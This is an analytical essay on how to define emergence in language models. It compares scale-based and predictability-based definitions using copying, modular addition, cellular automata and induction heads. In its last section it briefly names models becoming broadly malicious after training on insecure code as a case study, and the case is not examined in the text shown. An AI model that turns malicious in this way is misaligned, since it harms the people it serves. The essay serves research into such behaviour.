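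Havlík changes the story in a way that causes more trouble for the definition by scale. Suppose people had only ever built large models, and every ability they tested was present from the start. Without small models for comparison, nobody could call any ability emergent by scale, but the models would have the same abilities, and those would need explaining just as much. Defenders can fairly answer that an ability may be emergent even if nobody has trained the small models that would prove it. But then whether an existing model has emergent abilities depends on facts about models that don't exist.

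### A reconstruction of the argument

Holtzman and colleagues never set out a complete argument for defining emergence by predictability from parts. The following reconstruction combines remarks from different places in their paper:

1. People know exactly how each unit of a language model works.
2. That knowledge does not tell them what the whole model will do.
3. Other sciences call this kind of gap between parts and whole "emergence".
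4. The gap can exist in a single model, whatever its size.
5. So researchers should define emergence in language models by the gap.

People know how a language model's smallest units work. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function. If the inputs are 1 and 3, the weights are 2 and −1 and the constant is 0.5, the total is −0.5, and a neuron that turns negative numbers into zero outputs 0. Holtzman and colleagues add that researchers can record the entire state of a model at every step and repeat any run exactly. Neuroscientists cannot do this with a brain. Some fast methods of computation introduce small random differences between runs, but researchers can remove them by using slower methods.

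However, all of this requires the weights. The paper acknowledges that researchers who can use a model only through a company's interface have to make assumptions about its internals, and that the company may change the model without telling them. The premise is also less secure for larger parts. A Transformer's designers know the formula that an attention head follows, but training determines what the head does with it, and researchers have to investigate to find out.

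Knowing only the rule for a neuron is not enough to predict a model's behaviour, because models that behave very differently use the same rule with different weights. The claim that a model's behaviour is unpredictable from its parts is therefore only interesting if knowing the parts includes knowing every weight and connection. Even then, no general method exists for working out the regularities in the model's outputs without running it.

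*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) mentions a case in which researchers explained a behaviour from the models' weights. The models were small Transformers that could do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as the hours do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. By studying the weights, the researchers found that the networks converted addition into rotation around a circle. Later studies found that networks can learn more than one method for such sums. The researchers already knew that the networks could add, so they were explaining a behaviour, not predicting one. Even with tiny networks and a known task, this took a research project, so there is a real gap between having a model's weights and understanding its behaviour, though it may not be permanent.

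A behaviour may be hard to predict from a model's parts partly because nobody has described the behaviour precisely. Holtzman and colleagues imagine every company releasing all its models tomorrow. Researchers would then have ChatGPT's weights but still couldn't explain how it writes a short story, because nobody can explain how anything, including a person, writes one. The definition counts such behaviour as emergent whether the difficulty comes from the model's parts or from the lack of a precise description.

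Some scholars in other fields also call this gap emergence. According to McKenzie, the philosopher Karl Popper considered unpredictability in principle the key point of emergence, and the biologist Ernst Mayr defined emergent properties as ones that nobody could have predicted from knowledge of the lower-level components. *Critical brain dynamics at large scale* (2012) uses the word for collective patterns that we cannot derive from the equations for the individual parts. Zwirn's *Explaining Emergence* (2023) describes emergent behaviour as extremely difficult or impossible to predict from the local level.

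But this is only one established usage. *Types and Forms of Emergence* gives what it calls the common textbook definition, by which a system's property is emergent if none of the system's fundamental elements has it, however easy the property is to predict. It also quotes a philosophical dictionary that requires an emergent property to be both unpredictable and irreducible. McKenzie himself prefers novelty as the criterion, and calls predictability of the whole from its parts one of the most contested characteristics of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues say that being unexpected to a human observer isn't enough to make a capacity emergent. Other sciences therefore provide precedents for both Holtzman and colleagues' definition and its rivals.

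Language models also differ from the usual scientific examples of emergence, such as waves in water. Water molecules are much alike and nobody adjusted them to make waves, whereas training adjusts each weight in a network separately, for a purpose. Krakauer and colleagues observe that people rarely describe engineered systems as emergent, because somebody designed or trained them to produce the behaviour in question. They contrast such systems with quartz, whose electrical response to pressure was never a target of design, learning or selection. Copying falls between these cases. The Transformer wasn't designed to copy, but copying helps a model predict the next token, which is what it was trained to do. The comparison with water is therefore looser than Holtzman and colleagues suggest, but it still supports their point that knowledge of the small units leaves the large pattern unexplained.

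Even a small system can have a gap between knowing its rules and predicting its behaviour. McKenzie describes the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which Schelling worked out by hand on a checkerboard. Each piece represents a person who moves to a nearby empty square if too few of their neighbours share their colour. Even if everyone is content with only 30% of their neighbours being like them, the board ends up divided into large blocks of a single colour. Although Schelling wrote the whole rule himself, the result still surprised people.

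"Any size" is too strong, though. *Critical brain dynamics at large scale* says that emergent behaviour requires a large number of interacting non-linear elements, and that everything a few linear ones do can be anticipated mathematically. Havlík explains why non-linearity matters in neural networks. If one layer doubles a number and adds 1, and the next triples the result, the two together compute $3(2x+1) = 6x+3$, which a single layer could do. A stack of a hundred linear layers also reduces to one, so the extra layers add nothing. Real networks have a non-linear step between layers, which prevents this. The argument needs only the weaker premise that the gap can exist within one model of moderate size, without any comparison with smaller models.

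**Does the conclusion follow?** Even if all four premises are true, they show only that there is a gap and that some scientists would call it emergence. Wei and colleagues could reply that their usage also has a precedent, in physicists' work on phase transitions. To show that researchers should define emergence this way, the argument needs a further premise about what the word is for. The Newformer suggests one such premise, that researchers who cannot train models need a word for what they don't understand about the models they have. Most academic researchers were in that position in 2023, and the premise gives them a good reason to adopt the definition, but it gives no reason to somebody deciding whether to pay for a larger model.

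### Designed copying and discovered copying

Holtzman and colleagues say that emergent behaviours in language models are discovered, not designed. Their contrast is between two kinds of network that copy.

In See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, copying was designed. The researchers wanted a network to summarise news articles, and their baseline model had a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 words. It couldn't write any word outside the vocabulary, so when it summarised an article about the Nigerian president Muhammadu Buhari, it put a marker for an unknown word where each of his names should have been. They solved this with what they called a pointer-generator network, which gives each possible next word $w$ the probability

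$$P(w) = g\,V(w) + (1-g)\,A(w).$$

Here $V(w)$ is the probability that the baseline would give the word $w$, and $A(w)$ is the share of the network's attention that falls on $w$, summed over every occurrence in the article. The switch $g$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the network relies on the vocabulary. "Buhari" is not in the vocabulary, so the first term is zero. If $g = 0.4$ and half of the attention is on "Buhari", the name gets a probability of $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, so the network can write it.

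The copying mechanism added 1,153 parameters to a network of about 21.5 million. Anyone who reads the formula can see before training that the network will be able to copy, so this ability is not emergent by Holtzman and colleagues' definition.

The formula for a Transformer has no switch or separate term for copying. Holtzman and colleagues treat copying in Transformers as a side effect of the architecture. But they also cite research that found copying in LSTM language models, which handle earlier text quite differently, so the Transformer's design can't be the whole explanation. Both kinds of network probably copy because names and phrases recur in ordinary text, which means copying helps any network predict it. The LSTM result also supports the point of the Newformer story, since "copying" describes what both kinds of network do, while an explanation in terms of attention heads fits only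 Transformers.

See and colleagues' summariser shows that designed and discovered behaviour can occur in the same network. Its formula guarantees that it can copy words from the article, but how often it copies depends on a switch learned in training, so the rate can't be read from the formula. The network also repeated itself, which nobody wanted. To stop this, the researchers kept a running total of how much attention each word of the article had received and fed it back into the network. This was not enough by itself, so they added a penalty during training for attending to the same words again. Designed behaviour is therefore not always predictable, since a mechanism built to produce it may fail to do so.

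A behaviour that researchers discovered by observation was not necessarily hard to predict. People found copying, for example, by looking at the Transformer's outputs. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen it, or perhaps nobody tried. A researcher who had asked in advance what a network would do if it could look back at every earlier word and was trained to predict the next one might well have thought of copying. Holtzman and colleagues' examples are good evidence of how researchers learn about models, but weaker evidence that the behaviour was hard to predict, which the definition requires.

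### How much a behaviour explains

Holtzman and colleagues also give a formal account of what a behaviour is. They treat a model as a function

$$\mathcal{M}: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{R} \to \mathcal{Y},$$

which takes an input from the set $\mathcal{X}$ and some random numbers from $\mathcal{R}$ and produces an output in $\mathcal{Y}$. A behaviour is a simpler function

$$\mathcal{B}: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{F},$$

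which takes the same input and predicts some feature of the output. For example, $\mathcal{B}$ might predict whether the model will get stuck repeating a phrase. A behaviour in this sense is a rule that a researcher proposes about the model.

A good rule gives information about what the model will produce. The standard measure is the mutual information,

$$I(\mathcal{M};\mathcal{B}) = H(\mathcal{M}) - H(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{B}),$$

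where $H(\mathcal{M})$ is the entropy of the model's outputs, or how many bits it takes on average to record one, and $H(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{B})$ is how many it takes for someone who already knows what the rule predicts. Suppose that half the prompts ask a model for a city and half for a colour, and that it answers Paris, London, red or blue equally often. Recording one of four equally likely answers takes 2 bits. The rule "it names a city when the prompt asks for a city, and otherwise a colour" narrows the answer down to two, and recording which one takes 1 bit. The rule saves 1 bit.

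Mutual information alone would reward a useless rule. If the model's answers don't depend on chance, then a complete copy of the model is a rule that predicts every answer. It saves both bits and explains nothing. Holtzman and colleagues therefore also charge for the length of the rule, and look for the behaviour that minimises

$$|C(\mathcal{B})| + \alpha\, H(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{B}),$$

where $|C(\mathcal{B})|$ is the number of bits it takes to write the rule down and $\alpha$ is a weight that is larger when there are many outputs to explain. Say that the rule about cities and colours takes 10 bits to write down and a copy of the model takes 1,000. Having no rule costs $2\alpha$, the short rule costs $10+\alpha$, and the copy costs 1,000. The short rule wins whenever $\alpha$ is between 10 and 990.

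The value of a rule also depends on which inputs people care about. Holtzman and colleagues consider the case where every possible string of tokens is equally likely. Nearly all such strings are gibberish, so a rule about requests for cities would explain almost nothing, even if it worked perfectly for every real user. They say that rules that do well in this case are closer to a full reverse-engineering of the model but may be hard to find, because people tend to make predictions from features of human language.

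This account gives researchers a clear way to compare proposed behaviours, but it measures how much a behaviour explains, not how hard it was to predict. Neither formula includes the model's weights or any other parts. Suppose a programmer writes a short program that checks whether the prompt asks for a city or a colour and answers accordingly, and somebody else trains a network that gives exactly the same answers. The rule saves 1 bit and is equally short in both cases, so the formal account gives the same result for both. Yet anyone can read the rule in the program's code, whereas finding it in the network's weights could take months. By Holtzman and colleagues' definition of emergence, the behaviour may be emergent in the network but is certainly not emergent in the program. A measure of emergence would also need a term for the work of getting from the parts to the rule, which the paper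 doesn't supply. Holtzman and colleagues offer the formulas only as a working definition of "behaviour", and say that readers can follow the rest of the paper without them.

### Is everything a network does emergent?

One objection is that the definition covers too much. Nobody can look at the weights of a large model and predict that it will write grammatical sentences, name the capital of France or apologise when a user complains. If all of that is emergent, "emergent" means little more than "learned by a large network". The definition by scale at least separates some tasks from others, as it did in BIG-Bench.

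Some behaviour of a whole model is easy to predict from its parts, so the objection goes too far if it says that the definition covers everything. See and colleagues' baseline would never write "Buhari", whatever its weights, because the name wasn't in its vocabulary. A model that can read only 2,048 tokens at a time will ignore anything before them. The probabilities a model gives to all possible next tokens add up to 1. None of these regularities is emergent under this definition. The textbook definition by novelty has a worse problem here. Even these easy cases could count as emergent under it, because no single neuron can write a sentence or ignore the start of a long document.

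Difficulty also comes in degrees. Researchers know a good deal about which parts of a Transformer copy text, but very little about which parts enable it to write a story. The definition is probably best used to rank behaviours by difficulty instead of sorting them into two groups. A behaviour could then move down the ranking as researchers learned more. But ranking requires a measure of difficulty, which researchers don't yet have.

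A substantial part of the objection remains. Almost every behaviour that training produced in today's large models is hard to predict from the weights, so calling one of them emergent doesn't distinguish it from the others. This might not bother Holtzman and colleagues, because they use the word to describe the state of a whole field, in which researchers have to observe models much as biologists observe animals. But it is a drawback for anyone who hoped the label would pick out the behaviours that most need attention.

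### Later defenders

The definition by scale is still standard, but some researchers have argued that emergence should be defined by how hard a model's behaviour is to predict from its parts. Havlík makes the most sustained case for this view in a 2025 paper.

Havlík calls Wei and colleagues' definition "too phenomenological", meaning that it describes how scores look on a graph, not what happens inside the model. His example is a network that recognises cats. Each neuron does simple arithmetic, and no neuron or layer recognises a cat, so the ability belongs to the network as a whole. Holtzman and colleagues say that emergent behaviours are hard to predict. Havlík goes further, arguing that no analytical method leads from the neurons to the abilities or back, and that neither can be satisfactorily deduced from the other even in principle.

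Havlík's evidence doesn't establish that much. He relies partly on a comparison with physics, where philosophers still dispute whether the laws of heat can be fully derived from the motion of molecules. That dispute is about gases, and a similar limit might or might not apply to networks. Researchers have also traced one ability, modular addition, to the weights that produce it, which counts against his view. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion affected the trained network as much as replacing all the starting weights. This shows how hard it is to predict the details of a network before it is trained, but not how hard it is to predict a finished network's behaviour from its final weights. Two networks can also differ in many details and still recognise cats equally well.

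Havlík also objects to the idea that *only* unpredictable abilities are emergent. He concludes that any ability the network has and its neurons lack must be emergent. He thus accepts the objection that the definition covers too much, and replaces Holtzman and colleagues' test of difficulty of prediction with the textbook test of novelty.

In later work, Holtzman and Tan keep the idea that language models are discovered rather than designed. They conclude that if nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its parts, the best way to find it is to try different prompts and look for patterns, which they compare to behavioural science. One of their examples involves shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. By varying prompts, researchers found that a model could decode such a cipher but had trouble encoding it, and that it did much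 better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common online, than with others. A single test score would have hidden both patterns. Holtzman and Tan also say that prompting has revealed abilities nobody knew to look for, while research on models' internals has so far mostly confirmed what people already suspected. This is a generalisation by two advocates of prompting, but if it is right, it supports the premise that knowing a model's parts isn't enough to work out its behaviour.

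The behaviour they most want to find was unlikely beforehand, "because previous models couldn't do it", and is predictable afterwards, because people can use it reliably. They are describing good discoveries, not redefining emergence, but their description differs from the 2023 definition in two ways. It again compares a model with earlier ones, which the 2023 definition had made unnecessary, and it uses "predictable" to mean dependable in use. Chain-of-thought prompting is predictable in that sense, although nobody derived it from a model's weights.

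## What "hard to predict" means

Krakauer and colleagues ask what Wei and colleagues mean when they write that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted". The definition by predictability from parts raises the same question, because it depends almost entirely on what "hard to predict" means. A behaviour can be hard to predict for one person and easy for another who has more information, more computing power or a looser standard for prediction. Holtzman and colleagues specify only that the information should concern the model's parts. Depending on how the details they leave open are filled in, the definition includes almost everything a language model does, or nothing.

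### From the weights or from the recipe

Holtzman and colleagues don't quite settle what information the forecaster has. They introduce their definition with a remark about single neurons, which suggests that the forecaster has the finished weights. Soon afterwards they turn to what people can foresee before training, and write that "we cannot, in general, predict how structure will form". One of their examples is training a model on paired images and text in the hope that it will combine the two in its inferences, which often fails. Another is BERT, which turned out to do much of what a database of facts does, although nobody had trained it for that. In both cases the designers had a training recipe but no weights, so the examples don't show that someone with the weights would have been surprised.

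A behaviour can be easy to predict from a model's training recipe but hard to predict from its weights, or the reverse. Anyone can predict from the recipe that a model trained only on French text will write French, but somebody looking at a list of its billions of weights would struggle to say which language they encode. Zhao and colleagues' Transformers were trained with the same recipe, but only some of them learned to add long numbers, so whether a particular model can do this is determined by its weights and not by the recipe alone.

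The definition's wording favours including the weights, since they are among the parts of a finished model, but that reading leads to a more serious problem.

### Running the model

Anyone who has the weights can run the model on any prompt. Holtzman and colleagues point out that a network doesn't need to be simulated, because it is already executable code. If running the model counts as predicting its behaviour from its parts, it seems that nothing a model does is hard to predict.

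One answer is that a behaviour is a regularity across many prompts, not a single output, and nobody can run every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of ten tokens.

However, a sample of a model's replies is usually enough to predict its behaviour. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations for each token, so generating 10,000 replies of 100 tokens with GPT-3 takes about $3.5\times10^{17}$ FLOPs, roughly a millionth of its training compute. With a random sample of that size, we can estimate how often the model does something, such as repeating a phrase, to within about one percentage point. This method makes every common behaviour easy to predict and leaves only rare ones hard. If something happens once in a billion replies, seeing it once would take, on average, more than a tenth of the training compute. Nobody uses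 "emergent" to mean "rare", so the definition needs to distinguish simulation from other ways of predicting behaviour.

### Properties that only a simulation reveals

Philosophers had already met this problem in other computer models. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) described an "innocent" form of emergence that was by then commonplace in several sciences, including the study of neural networks. He calls a property of a system weakly emergent if people can derive it from the parts and their rules, but only by simulating the system. A network's behaviour can therefore be emergent even if people can predict it by running the network, as long as there is no shorter way to derive it.

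Bedau illustrates the idea with cellular automata in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. The simplest cellular automaton is a row of cells, each live (1) or dead (0). At every step, each cell's new state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns a new state to each combination, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

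Under rule 90, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its neighbours is live now. Under rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's state, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is live. The table shows what happens when each rule starts from one live cell.

| Step | Rule 90 | Binomial coefficients | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 0 1 | 1, 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 1 0 0 0 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 |
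| 3 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Each live cell sends a signal to the left and to the right, and two signals that arrive at the same cell cancel out. A cell is therefore live if an odd number of paths lead to it from the starting cell. The number of paths that take $k$ steps to the right out of $t$ is the binomial coefficient $\binom{t}{k}$, so the cell at position $2k-t$ is live at step $t$ exactly when

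$$\binom{t}{k} \equiv 1 \pmod 2.$$

At step 4 the coefficients are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. Only the first and last are odd, so only the two end cells are live.

The same arithmetic works much further ahead. The number of live cells at step $t$ is $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of ones when $t$ is written in binary. One million has seven ones, so there are 128 live cells at step 1,000,000. Working this out takes a few seconds with a pencil, while a simulation would need about a trillion cell updates. The shortcut also works for a random starting row, even though rule 90 then produces what looks like noise. One overlays the pattern from each live cell and keeps the cells that an odd number of patterns cover. Disordered output is therefore a poor sign that prediction is hard.

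Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after a million steps much faster than working through all million. He suspected from numerical experiments that most rules with complex behaviour are irreducible. If rule 30 is, its distant future is weakly emergent and rule 90's is not, even though the two rules are about equally simple.

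Once researchers had worked out from the trained modular-addition network's weights how it adds, they could predict its answer to any sum by doing the sum themselves. This shortcut takes little work to use, but finding it took a research project. By Bedau's test the network's answers are not weakly emergent, yet before that project most people would have said they were hard to predict from the weights. "Hard" can mean that making a prediction takes a lot of work or that discovering how to make it does, and Holtzman and colleagues don't distinguish the two.

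### Unexpected and underivable

The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "weak emergence" differently. In *Varieties of Emergence*, he calls a high-level phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the low-level domain. The fuller version quoted on the website Closer to Truth also requires the phenomenon to arise from that domain. Chalmers's definition depends on what people expect, whereas Bedau's depends on what they can derive. Rule 90's sudden collapse to two live cells would surprise most people who know only the rule, so it is weakly emergent for Chalmers but not for Bedau. Someone experienced with rule 30 may expect a disordered row at step 1,000, even though the exact row may be derivable only by simulation. Holtzman and colleagues' phrase could be read either way.

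Chalmers contrasts weak emergence with strong emergence, in which nobody could deduce the facts about the phenomenon from the low-level facts, even in principle. He notes that about half the papers for one workshop concerned each kind, and warns that the participants might misunderstand each other as a result.

A language model's outputs are not strongly emergent. The model takes inputs up to a fixed length, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and an imaginary computer with enough time could list the model's output probabilities for every one. This counts against Havlík's claim that nobody can satisfactorily deduce a network's abilities from its neurons even in principle, at least for abilities that people can define as patterns in the outputs.

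Strong emergence is slightly harder to rule out in physics than in an artificial neural network. In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, Carroll and Parola (2024) argue that if consciousness were strongly emergent, the electrons in a brain would have to depart from the predictions of quantum field theory. They see no reason to expect this but accept that it is logically possible, because experiments usually involve small numbers of particles and might miss an effect that appears only in something like a brain. The same possibility doesn't exist for an artificial neuron, because its rule is exact in a network of any size.

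### Predicting less detail

Whether something is predictable also depends on how much detail the prediction has to contain. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to coarse-grain all 256 rules, which means replacing many low-level variables with fewer higher-level ones that still predict what the system does. They divided the row into blocks of $N$ cells, turned each block into one coarse cell, and looked for a new rule that would predict the coarse cells without the original ones. The two routes to the coarse future have to agree:

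$$P\big(f^{\,Tt}(a)\big) = g^{\,t}\big(P(a)\big).$$

Here $a$ is the starting row, $f$ is one step of the original rule, $P$ turns blocks into coarse cells, $g$ is one step of the coarse rule, and $T$ is the number of original steps in one coarse step. Running the original rule and then discarding detail must give the same result as discarding detail first and then running the coarse rule.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's main example is rule 146, which produces apparently random patterns. Under this rule, a live cell stays live if both its neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly one neighbour is. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as live only if all three cells were. Three live cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, and so from nine in a row, or three live blocks, three steps earlier. If three steps count as one coarse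 step, a block is live only if it and both its neighbours were live one coarse step before. This is rule 128, under which every live region shrinks from both ends. The solid blocks in rule 146 are therefore completely predictable, although the fine pattern around them looks random.

The forecast takes little computation partly because it contains so little information. If half the cells are live at the start, at random, the chance that nine neighbouring cells are all live is 1 in 512. After a single coarse step, the prediction for nearly every block is "not solid". Rule 110, which can imitate any computer program and is therefore irreducible, is an even more extreme case. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained it by marking every block containing the sequence 01010. Rule 110 never produces that sequence, so the coarse forecast is that all marks vanish after the start. They call this result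 trivial, and also obtained it for rule 54.

They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 was among the 16 they could not, and they could not tell whether they failed for some deep reason or because their computers were too slow to try larger blocks. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that the chance of finding a coarse description approaches certainty as the blocks get larger.

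Holtzman and colleagues' descriptions of language model behaviours also leave out most of the detail. "It will get stuck in a loop" is a claim about one feature of a reply, not its wording. So proving that nobody could foresee a model's exact reply without running it would not show that its behaviours were hard to predict.

Carroll and Parola use the same equation to define emergence. They classify cases by the relation between the two levels to avoid words such as "novel" and "surprising", which they regard as subjective.

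| Type | Relation between the levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The lower level has no natural division into parts | Classical mechanics, from quantum mechanics |
| 1a, direct | Each higher-level part consists of particular lower-level parts, and a short formula connects them | The motion of the Earth's centre of mass |
| 1b, incompressible | As in 1a, but nothing much shorter than a full list connects them | Gliders in the Game of Life |
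| 2, nonlocal | Higher-level things depend on parts scattered through the system | A treaty between countries |
| 3, augmented | The higher level contains something that the lower level lacks | Close to strong emergence |

(The Game of Life is an automaton on a two-dimensional grid, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels across it.)

Type 1b replaces "hard to foresee" with a criterion based on the length of a description. A short formula gives the Earth's centre of mass from the positions and masses of its particles, but to say which cells form a glider, one more or less has to draw it. This removes the observer's feelings from the definition, but the length of a description is different from the difficulty of finding it. A drawing of five cells is short, even if nothing shorter will do, and it doesn't show how hard it would have been to guess from the rules that gliders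 exist.

### A predictor with a time limit

The remaining details are who makes the prediction and at what cost. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build both into the definition. Their observer is any computer program that assigns probabilities to data within a time limit $T$. Among all such programs, they take the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

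where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data $X$ with the program's help. For the winning program, they call the first term epiplexity and the second time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is the structure that a program with that much time can usefully learn, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to it. Holtzman and colleagues' measure of a behaviour also adds the length of a rule to what the rule leaves unexplained, but puts no limit on how long the rule takes to run.

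Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up the amount by which the loss on each training token exceeded the final loss. If a network's loss on four successive tokens were 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits, the estimate would be $2+1=3$ bits. The estimate is low both for data the network learns at once and for data on which it never improves.

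They tested this on three cellular automata by training Transformers to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. The network soon learned to predict rule 15, which is periodic, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. It made no progress on rule 30, so entropy was high and epiplexity was almost zero. Under rule 54, a cell changes state whenever at least one neighbour is live. The loss on this rule kept falling during training, and epiplexity was high. Rule 54 produces gliders, and a network can improve its forecasts by learning how they move and collide.

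Their definition of emergence, Definition 14, compares two observers, one with far less time than the other, as the system gets larger. A rule is "epiplexity-emergent" if two conditions hold:

1. To predict one step, the two observers need programs whose lengths differ by no more than a fixed amount, however large the system is.
2. To predict many steps, the observer with less time needs a longer program than the other, and the difference grows without limit as the system grows.

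An observer with plenty of time can predict the Game of Life using a short program that applies the rule repeatedly. An observer without enough time to finish running that program does better with a catalogue of gliders and other patterns, their speeds and the results of their collisions, and a larger board needs a larger catalogue. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult.

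Rule 30 would probably fail the second condition, because the observer with less time finds nothing worth putting in a catalogue. Its future is as hard to predict as that of any automaton in this family, but that difficulty is not enough to make it emergent. Holtzman and colleagues' definition works similarly if "behaviour" means a regularity, since noise has no regularity to predict.

To look for emergence in practice, Finzi and colleagues trained Transformers to predict rule 54 over 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others also wrote out intermediate rows, much as a model does in chain-of-thought prompting. With small amounts of compute, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as compute increased. Beyond a certain amount, networks that wrote out 16 rows, one for every four steps, suddenly did better, and both the total description length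 and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Writing out two, four or eight rows gave no advantage, probably because the gaps between rows were still too long for the extra writing to help.

According to the researchers, the direct networks learned more and more facts about gliders, while the successful step-by-step networks learned the rule itself and applied it repeatedly. The drop in epiplexity fits this explanation well, but it is indirect evidence of what the networks learned. The experiment also used only one row size, and Definition 14 concerns what happens as the size increases, so the experiment illustrates the definition but does not fully test it. Finzi and colleagues add that such drops are uncommon. With natural data and realistic amounts of compute, they expect more compute to reveal more structure, because no short program that generates the data is feasible with that much compute.

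### Is emergence only ignorance?

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim objected that what people can predict depends on the theories they have, so calling a property emergent describes the limits of current theory. Their objection applies to every definition based on prediction. Under such a definition, superconductivity would have been emergent for the 30 years in which physicists had the relevant laws but no explanation, and would have stopped being emergent once they explained it, although the metals had not changed. Similarly, Rule 90 is emergent for someone who has not thought of using binomial coefficients. McKenzie lists unpredictability among the subjective characteristics of emergence, and Carroll and Parola worry that a property that seems impossible to derive may be one that nobody has derived yet.

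One reply is to accept this. "Emergent" would then describe how a behaviour relates to what people know at a certain date, as "unsolved" does for a problem in mathematics. This is reasonable for Holtzman and colleagues' purposes, because they want researchers to notice how much of a model's behaviour nobody can explain, and a list of emergent behaviours would show what work remains. But readers would learn little about a model from a claim of emergence unless it came with a date and a description of the methods people had tried. Two models would also be hard to compare if researchers had studied one of them for much longer.

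On Bedau's account, weak emergence is objective if "only by simulation" means that no shortcut exists, whether or not anyone has looked for one. Learning the binomial formula then corrects a mistake about rule 90 but doesn't change whether its behaviour is weakly emergent. But people can rarely establish weak emergence in this sense. When Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote their first paper, they knew of a proof of irreducibility for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110.

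Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* adds a second condition, that a short description of the system's large-scale states must exist. This is meant to exclude pure noise, which is also underivable but which few people would call emergent. She argues that the resulting account describes the systems themselves and not merely what people know about them. However, the usual measure of compressibility is the length of the shortest program that produces something, regardless of running time. By that measure, even the apparent noise that rule 30 produces from one live cell is highly compressible, because the rule itself is a short program. Excluding such cases requires a limit on running time, which makes the definition depend again on an observer with limited resources.

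Finzi and colleagues fix those resources. Epiplexity refers to the best program that exists within the time limit, including programs nobody has thought of, so a longer time limit can change it but a new theory cannot. It is still relative to a stated amount of computation, but two researchers can agree on that amount even if they know different things. This seems the best of the replies for anyone who wants to measure emergence, though the measurements still depend on what people know. The estimates come from networks that people know how to train, and a better architecture might yield a shorter program, which would change the estimate but not the epiplexity itself.

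### What it would take to measure a language model

Finzi and colleagues measured epiplexity by training language models with up to 160 million parameters on web text, chess games and small images. They found the most epiplexity in the web text and the least in the images, where over 99% of the information looked random. These figures describe what a model can learn from data, not how hard the trained model's own behaviour is to predict. The rule 54 experiment likewise used the Transformer as the observer and the automaton as the system to predict.

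To apply Definition 14 to a language model, researchers would have to replace the automaton with the model. One step could be the generation of one token, and many steps a whole reply. An observer with enough time would run the model, but the observer's program would have to contain billions of weights unless researchers gave them to both observers at the start, which the definition allows. A bigger obstacle is that the definition concerns systems that grow without limit, while a finished model has one size. A version for a single model would have to compare two fixed time limits, and someone would have to decide how large a gap counts as emergence.

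Israeli and Goldenfeld's search is even harder to apply to language models. A block of three cells has eight possible states, so there are only 256 ways to turn it into a single live or dead cell, and a computer can try them all. One layer of a language model has thousands of neurons whose values vary continuously, so there is no such list to search. In the loosest sense, a behaviour is predictable if someone with the weights could forecast it with less computation than it takes to sample the model's replies. Even testing that requires a description of the behaviour precise enough for two people to agree on whether the forecast was right.

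## Three behaviours tested against both definitions

Both definitions are easier to judge on behaviours that researchers have studied closely. Three such behaviours are completing a pattern from earlier in a text, adding numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and becoming broadly malicious after training on insecure code. In each case, people noticed the behaviour in a network's outputs before they looked inside the network for an explanation. Under the definition by predictability from parts, a behaviour can therefore count as emergent before it is explained but not afterwards.

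### Copying and completing patterns

Holtzman and colleagues describe how research on attention heads that copy text led to the discovery of induction heads, which can continue a pattern that is new to the model.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how this works. At the current token, an attention head computes a query, compares it with a key computed at every position so far, and brings over information from the positions whose keys match. One such head can't continue a pattern by itself. Suppose a text has mentioned "the Dursleys" and has now reached "the Durs" again, and that the model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". A head could match the second "urs" to the first, but the model needs the token that came after the first "urs". Two heads in different layers can find it:

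1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token into the position after it. The first "leys" now carries a label that amounts to "preceded by 'urs'".
2. An induction head, in a later layer, forms a query from the current token, the second "urs". This query matches positions with the label "preceded by 'urs'", so the head attends to the first "leys".
3. The induction head copies "leys" from there into the model's prediction, which makes "leys" more likely as the next token.

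These steps work for any tokens, so a model with induction heads can repeat even a random string.

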